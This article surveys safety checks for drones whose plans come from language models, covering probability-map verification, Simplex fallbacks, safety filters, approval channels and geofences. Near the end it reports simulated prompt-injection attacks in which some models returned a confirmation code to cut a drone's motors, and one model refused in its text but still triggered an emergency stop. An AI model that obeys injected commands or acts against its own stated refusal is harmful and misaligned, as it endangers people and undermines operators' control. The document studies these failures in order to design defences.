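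A separate program, which doesn't use a language model, then compares the proposal with a probability map. For each cell c of the map, it calculates

p(c) = R(c) × A(c),

where R(c) measures how easily the person could have reached the cell and A(c) measures how strongly features such as trails and shorelines attract people there. The program combines cells into search areas and scores each proposed area in two ways. One is its rank among the candidates, and the other is its score divided by the best candidate's score. If the best area scores 0.5 and the proposed area 0.3, the ratio is 0.6.

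The two measures catch different mistakes. The second-ranked area may still be a poor choice if one area on the map stands out, and a low-ranked area may be almost as good as the best if the map is nearly flat. The program accepts a plan that scores well on both measures, alerts a person if the plan meets a lower threshold on either, and rejects the rest. It relaxes the thresholds when the map is uncertain.

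The researchers ran 360 tests based on five regions where real searches had taken place. Before the map took the new clue into account, the results were:

| Location of the clue | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the expected search area (240 tests) | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from it (120 tests) | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The check clearly distinguished likely places from unlikely ones. These figures aren't accuracy rates, though, because a plan to search an unlikely area may be right if the person went there. When the program updated its map with the clue before the check, it accepted more plans in both groups.

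The update also makes the check less independent, because the program adds a clue to the map only if the language model has judged it at least moderately relevant. If the model mistakes someone else's hat for the missing person's, that mistake can affect both the plan and the map used to check it. This didn't happen in the tests, where the model correctly rejected all ten irrelevant clues, but ten is a small sample. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues warn about shared evidence and about faults in the checking program itself.

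Their design also includes a cost model to reject searches that would take too much time or power, but the experiments did not use it. On a server, the model's work took about 12 seconds, and the probability check then took from about 3 seconds for a region of 1 km² to a minute for 66 km². A drone that uses 4 percentage points of battery a minute while hovering would use almost 5% of its battery in the slower case. The design avoids some of this idle battery use by having the drone continue its current task while a person reviews the proposal.

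### Handing control to a simple fallback

A plan can pass every check and still go wrong in flight, for example if a gust pushes the drone towards the mast. The *Simplex architecture* handles this by pairing a capable but unproven controller with a simpler, trusted one. A monitor watches the flight and switches to the trusted controller before the situation becomes unsafe. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper on upgrading control systems. They trace its use in aerospace to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who called the idea "using simplicity to control complexity".

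The Boeing 777 is a well-known example. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it has a complex main controller and a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. The fallback doesn't have to do everything the main controller does, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. At the mast, the drone's fallback only has to follow the tested circle to the near side, return and land, without inspecting anything.

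ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turns the idea into a standard for aircraft with functions that nobody has assured by the usual aviation methods, including nondeterministic algorithms and machine learning. ASTM is an international standards organisation, and it calls the approach *run-time assurance*. In its terms, the mast mission would have these parts:

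| Part in the standard | At the mast |
|---|---|
| Complex function | The language model and the software that turns its output into a plan |
| Input manager | Software that checks whether the sensor readings agree with one another |
| Safety monitor | Software that compares the flight with the limits |
| Switch | Software that decides which commands reach the autopilot |
| Recovery function | The tested return, or a human pilot |

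The standard separates the boundary the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. At the mast, the boundary is 6 m from the axis and the threshold is 12 m from it. Crossing the threshold is a normal reason to switch, but crossing the boundary means the whole protection system has failed.

Nagarajan and colleagues add a test of whether the protection is complete. At every point where the complex function may operate, a monitor must be able to detect trouble and a recovery function must be able to deal with it. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation there. Suppose the tested return works from anywhere on the circle in a 5 m/s wind but fails from the far side in 8 m/s. The protection is then incomplete above 5 m/s, even though the monitor can measure the wind.

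The parts also need to be as trustworthy as the job requires. If a script enforces a geofence that protects people on the ground, it needs to be carefully written and thoroughly tested. Such testing is possible because the script is simpler than a language model, but that simplicity doesn't make the testing unnecessary.

A monitor can fail for the same reason as the model if both use the same sensor. DroneServer's safety checks, for example, did not detect the height error from the warm pressure sensor. A second height measurement, perhaps from a downward-pointing laser, could reveal such an error. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of a system can share a design fault, so a backup should use a different algorithm or type of sensor.

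Control can also switch back and forth near the threshold, which is called *chattering*. If the fallback moves the drone from 11.9 m to 12.1 m and the model immediately regains control, the drone may turn inwards again. The software could wait until the drone reaches 13 m and a person confirms before returning control to the model.

It is sometimes impossible to prove beforehand that a fallback is safe from every position. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a related approach, which is to keep the most recently computed safe path ready at all times. At the mast, software using this approach would accept a new leg only after finding a safe return from it. If it couldn't find one, the drone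 would use the return it already had.

### Filters that alter commands

A Simplex switch replaces the model's entire plan, while a *safety filter* adjusts only individual commands. The filter lets the mission continue, but the aircraft then flies a path that neither the model nor the operator wrote.

*SkySim* (Shibu, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter for swarms of up to 30 simulated drones. A language model chooses a target for each drone. If a target is outside the permitted area, the system rejects it and makes the drone hold its position. For the other drones, the filter updates speeds 20 times a second, pulling each drone towards its target and pushing apart any two that come within 0.8 m. It also limits speeds to 0.5 m/s.

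In one test, the researchers ordered ten drones to the same point. The distance between drones briefly fell below 0.8 m, but none collided. In another, drones swapped places by flying through the middle of the swarm, and again none collided. The whole study took place in simulation with perfect position data, so it doesn't show how well the filter would work with GPS errors or lost messages.

The formulas show how much a filter can change a plan. Suppose two drones approach the same target from opposite sides and are d metres apart, so each is d/2 from the target. The pull on each is d/2 and the push is 2 × (0.8 − d). They balance when

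d/2 = 2 × (0.8 − d), so d = 0.64 m.

Both drones stop 32 cm short of the target. This is much better than a collision, but the model could wait indefinitely for them to arrive. Shibu and colleagues acknowledge that drones can get stuck in this kind of balance, especially among many obstacles. A similar filter at the mast could leave a drone hovering in front of it, pulled towards a target on the far side and pushed back by the keep-out cylinder, until the battery limit ended the flight.

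A filter therefore belongs in the simulator and in the manifest, like any other flight software. When a stored plan is simulated, the filter should ideally make no changes, because any change means the plan came too close to a limit. In the real flight, a small correction for a gust may still fit within the margins. If the filter changes the path by more than a set amount, say 2 m, or keeps acting for several seconds, the software should stop treating the flight as the tested one and switch to the fallback.

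### Approval for larger changes

A person can consider things missing from the software's list of requirements, such as whether the new building is the right one. To do that, they need to see the complete new path, its margins and how it differs from the old plan, not just a message such as "Approve updated mission?"

The approval also has to come through a channel the model can't use. In DroneServer, a dangerous command first produces a warning and a one-time code, which the client must send back to confirm. The server sends this code to the model itself. In simulated attacks where the prompt ordered the model to cut the motors, some models sent back the code and cut them. One version of Grok 4.20 did so in all ten trials, while the same model with reasoning switched on refused every time. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the confirmation should use a separate channel, but they haven't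 built one. A button on the operator's screen would work if the model's software couldn't press it.

Changes to a shared route may also need approval from a drone traffic service, which keeps track of the flights that operators plan to make. Prozhoha (2025), in *Mission Plan Handoff Architecture For MAVLink Shim*, describes a design for this at the delivery company DroneUp:

1. The drone's software creates a new route, for example because the drone has to return to its launch point.
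2. It sends the route to a company server with an identifier and the time of creation.
3. The server submits the route to the traffic service.
4. If the service approves, the server tells the drone, and the pilot's display shows the new plan.
5. If the service rejects the route, the drone tries an alternative if it has one.
6. If there is no approved alternative, the drone flies a fallback return and marks the update "skipApproval". The return goes ahead without approval, but the company's systems still receive the route.

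The drone also uses the fallback if it can't reach the server after three attempts. When the connection returns, it reports the plan it is flying. The time stamp is meant to stop an old update from replacing a newer one, although Prozhoha still lists conflicts between updates as a possible drawback.

This design record has no flight results, but it addresses a problem that simpler approval rules overlook. A drone can't stay in the air indefinitely if a service rejects its route home. The exception to approval should apply only to a return that the operator has simulated. Only the fallback software should be able to use it, because a language model that could set "skipApproval" on any route could bypass approval entirely.

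Traffic approval and simulation also cover different risks. A traffic service may approve a route because no other drone is using the airspace, even if the route passes through a mast, so the new plan still needs its own check.

### One procedure for three requests

An operator can combine the methods in the following order. The enforced limits, the monitor and the pilot's controls stay active throughout.

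1. **Read back the request.** The software shows the operator the exact values that the model has chosen.
2. **Check the purpose and the boundary.** If the change needs a new kind of action, a larger geofence or different airspace, the drone doesn't adopt it without approval from a person and, where necessary, the traffic service.
3. **Check the battery.** The remaining charge must cover the change, any waiting time and the return, with 20% left.
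4. **Look for a tested branch.** If one fits and its starting conditions hold, the drone flies it.
5. **Apply the edit rules.** If only permitted values change, the software builds the new plan and checks its margins.
6. **Simulate anything else.** The simulation starts from the drone's expected position and includes the return. If the plan passes, a person approves it.
7. **Keep a way out.** If the change fails or runs out of time, the drone continues with the old plan. If the old plan has become unsafe, it uses the tested fallback.

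Suppose the drone is flying the mast circle when it receives each of these requests.

When the operator asks to "widen the circle by 2 m", the model sets the radius to 17 m. The software reads this back, so the operator can correct it if they meant the diameter, which would make the radius 16 m. If they did mean the radius, the edit rule rejects 17 m because the drone could stray to 19 m from the axis, where each pixel of the photographs would cover 5.07 mm instead of the permitted 5 mm. The rule offers 16.5 m instead. The operator can accept that, or decide that slightly coarser photographs are good enough and ask for a check of the 17 m circle, which would keep the drone at least 9 m outside the keep-out cylinder and use only about 1.6 percentage points more battery for a full lap.

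Suppose the drone is asked during the flight to inspect a second mast, which stands 35 m from the first and inside the geofence. A circle of 15 m radius around it, allowing for 2 m of straying, reaches 35 + 15 + 2 = 52 m from the centre, just within the 54 m threshold. Every waypoint therefore passes the geofence check, but the battery check fails because a second lap alone would use too much charge. The drone finishes the first inspection and returns. The operator then fits a new battery, simulates a plan for the second mast and flies it as a new mission.

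With a larger battery, the request would reach the simulation step, because the second circle is neither a tested branch nor a permitted edit. The simulation would have to include the route between the masts.

If the drone is asked to "follow that person off the site," it continues its inspection while the operator decides what to do, because the mast mission doesn't permit following people and the request would require leaving the geofence. Even if the operator approves, nobody knows the person's route, so there is no exact path to simulate or send to a traffic service. Following the person would need a separate mission with a wider geofence, an approved area instead of a single route, and simulations of people moving in different ways. If the person is in danger and there is no time for this, a human pilot can take over, but the mast simulations then provide almost no evidence about the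 rest of the flight.

### Plans inside every limit that do the wrong task

A drone can stay within every limit and still inspect the wrong mast. Ramos Silva and Burke concede that their server "cannot guarantee the commander's intent". A tighter geofence would prevent this error only if it excluded the wrong mast.

The best remedy is to state the mission's purpose in a form that software or a person can check. For an inspection, the software could compare the mast's coordinates with the work order and require photographs from all sides. Reading the request back also helps, as the confusion between radius and diameter showed. Neither measure catches a requirement that nobody thought to state.

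Checking only the plans that the model proposes also misses cases where it should have proposed one but didn't. In the search-and-rescue tests, the model missed three of 50 relevant clues. In one case, it dismissed campfire smoke as unimportant, so there was no search plan to check against the probability map. The operator would need a separate check on dismissed clues, perhaps by having a person review a sample of them, but that would take up attention that the automation was supposed to save.

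### Limits that block an escape

Tight limits can also cause an accident. If a crane's arm swings towards the drone, the only escape route may cross the geofence, and software that prevents the drone from crossing it could keep the drone in danger.

Operators can reduce this risk by leaving room between the model's limits and the outer boundary. If the model may use only the inner 54 m, a tested escape can use some of the remaining 6 m. Whether the drone should ever cross the outer boundary depends on what the boundary protects. Crossing the edge of an empty field to avoid a crane may be reasonable, but not if it puts the drone in the path of a helicopter. In a German Aerospace Center project that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, a cargo drone that violates its geofence ends its flight, because the priority is to keep it from flying over populated areas.

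The rules can also distinguish actions that reduce risk from actions that add it. When DroneServer has no current data from the aircraft, it still accepts commands to land, return, hold position or make an emergency stop, but refuses commands to take off or fly somewhere new. This is a sensible default, but a return can be dangerous if the mast is in the way, so each site needs its own tested list of allowed commands.

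Emergency exceptions need as much care as the limits. DroneServer originally required confirmation for its command to cut the motors, but not for an emergency-stop command that could also cut them. In one simulated attack, GPT-5.2 refused every harmful instruction in its written response, but then used the emergency stop, which cut the motors. Ramos Silva and Burke have since added confirmation to the emergency stop. The model can still land the drone or return it immediately, without confirmation.
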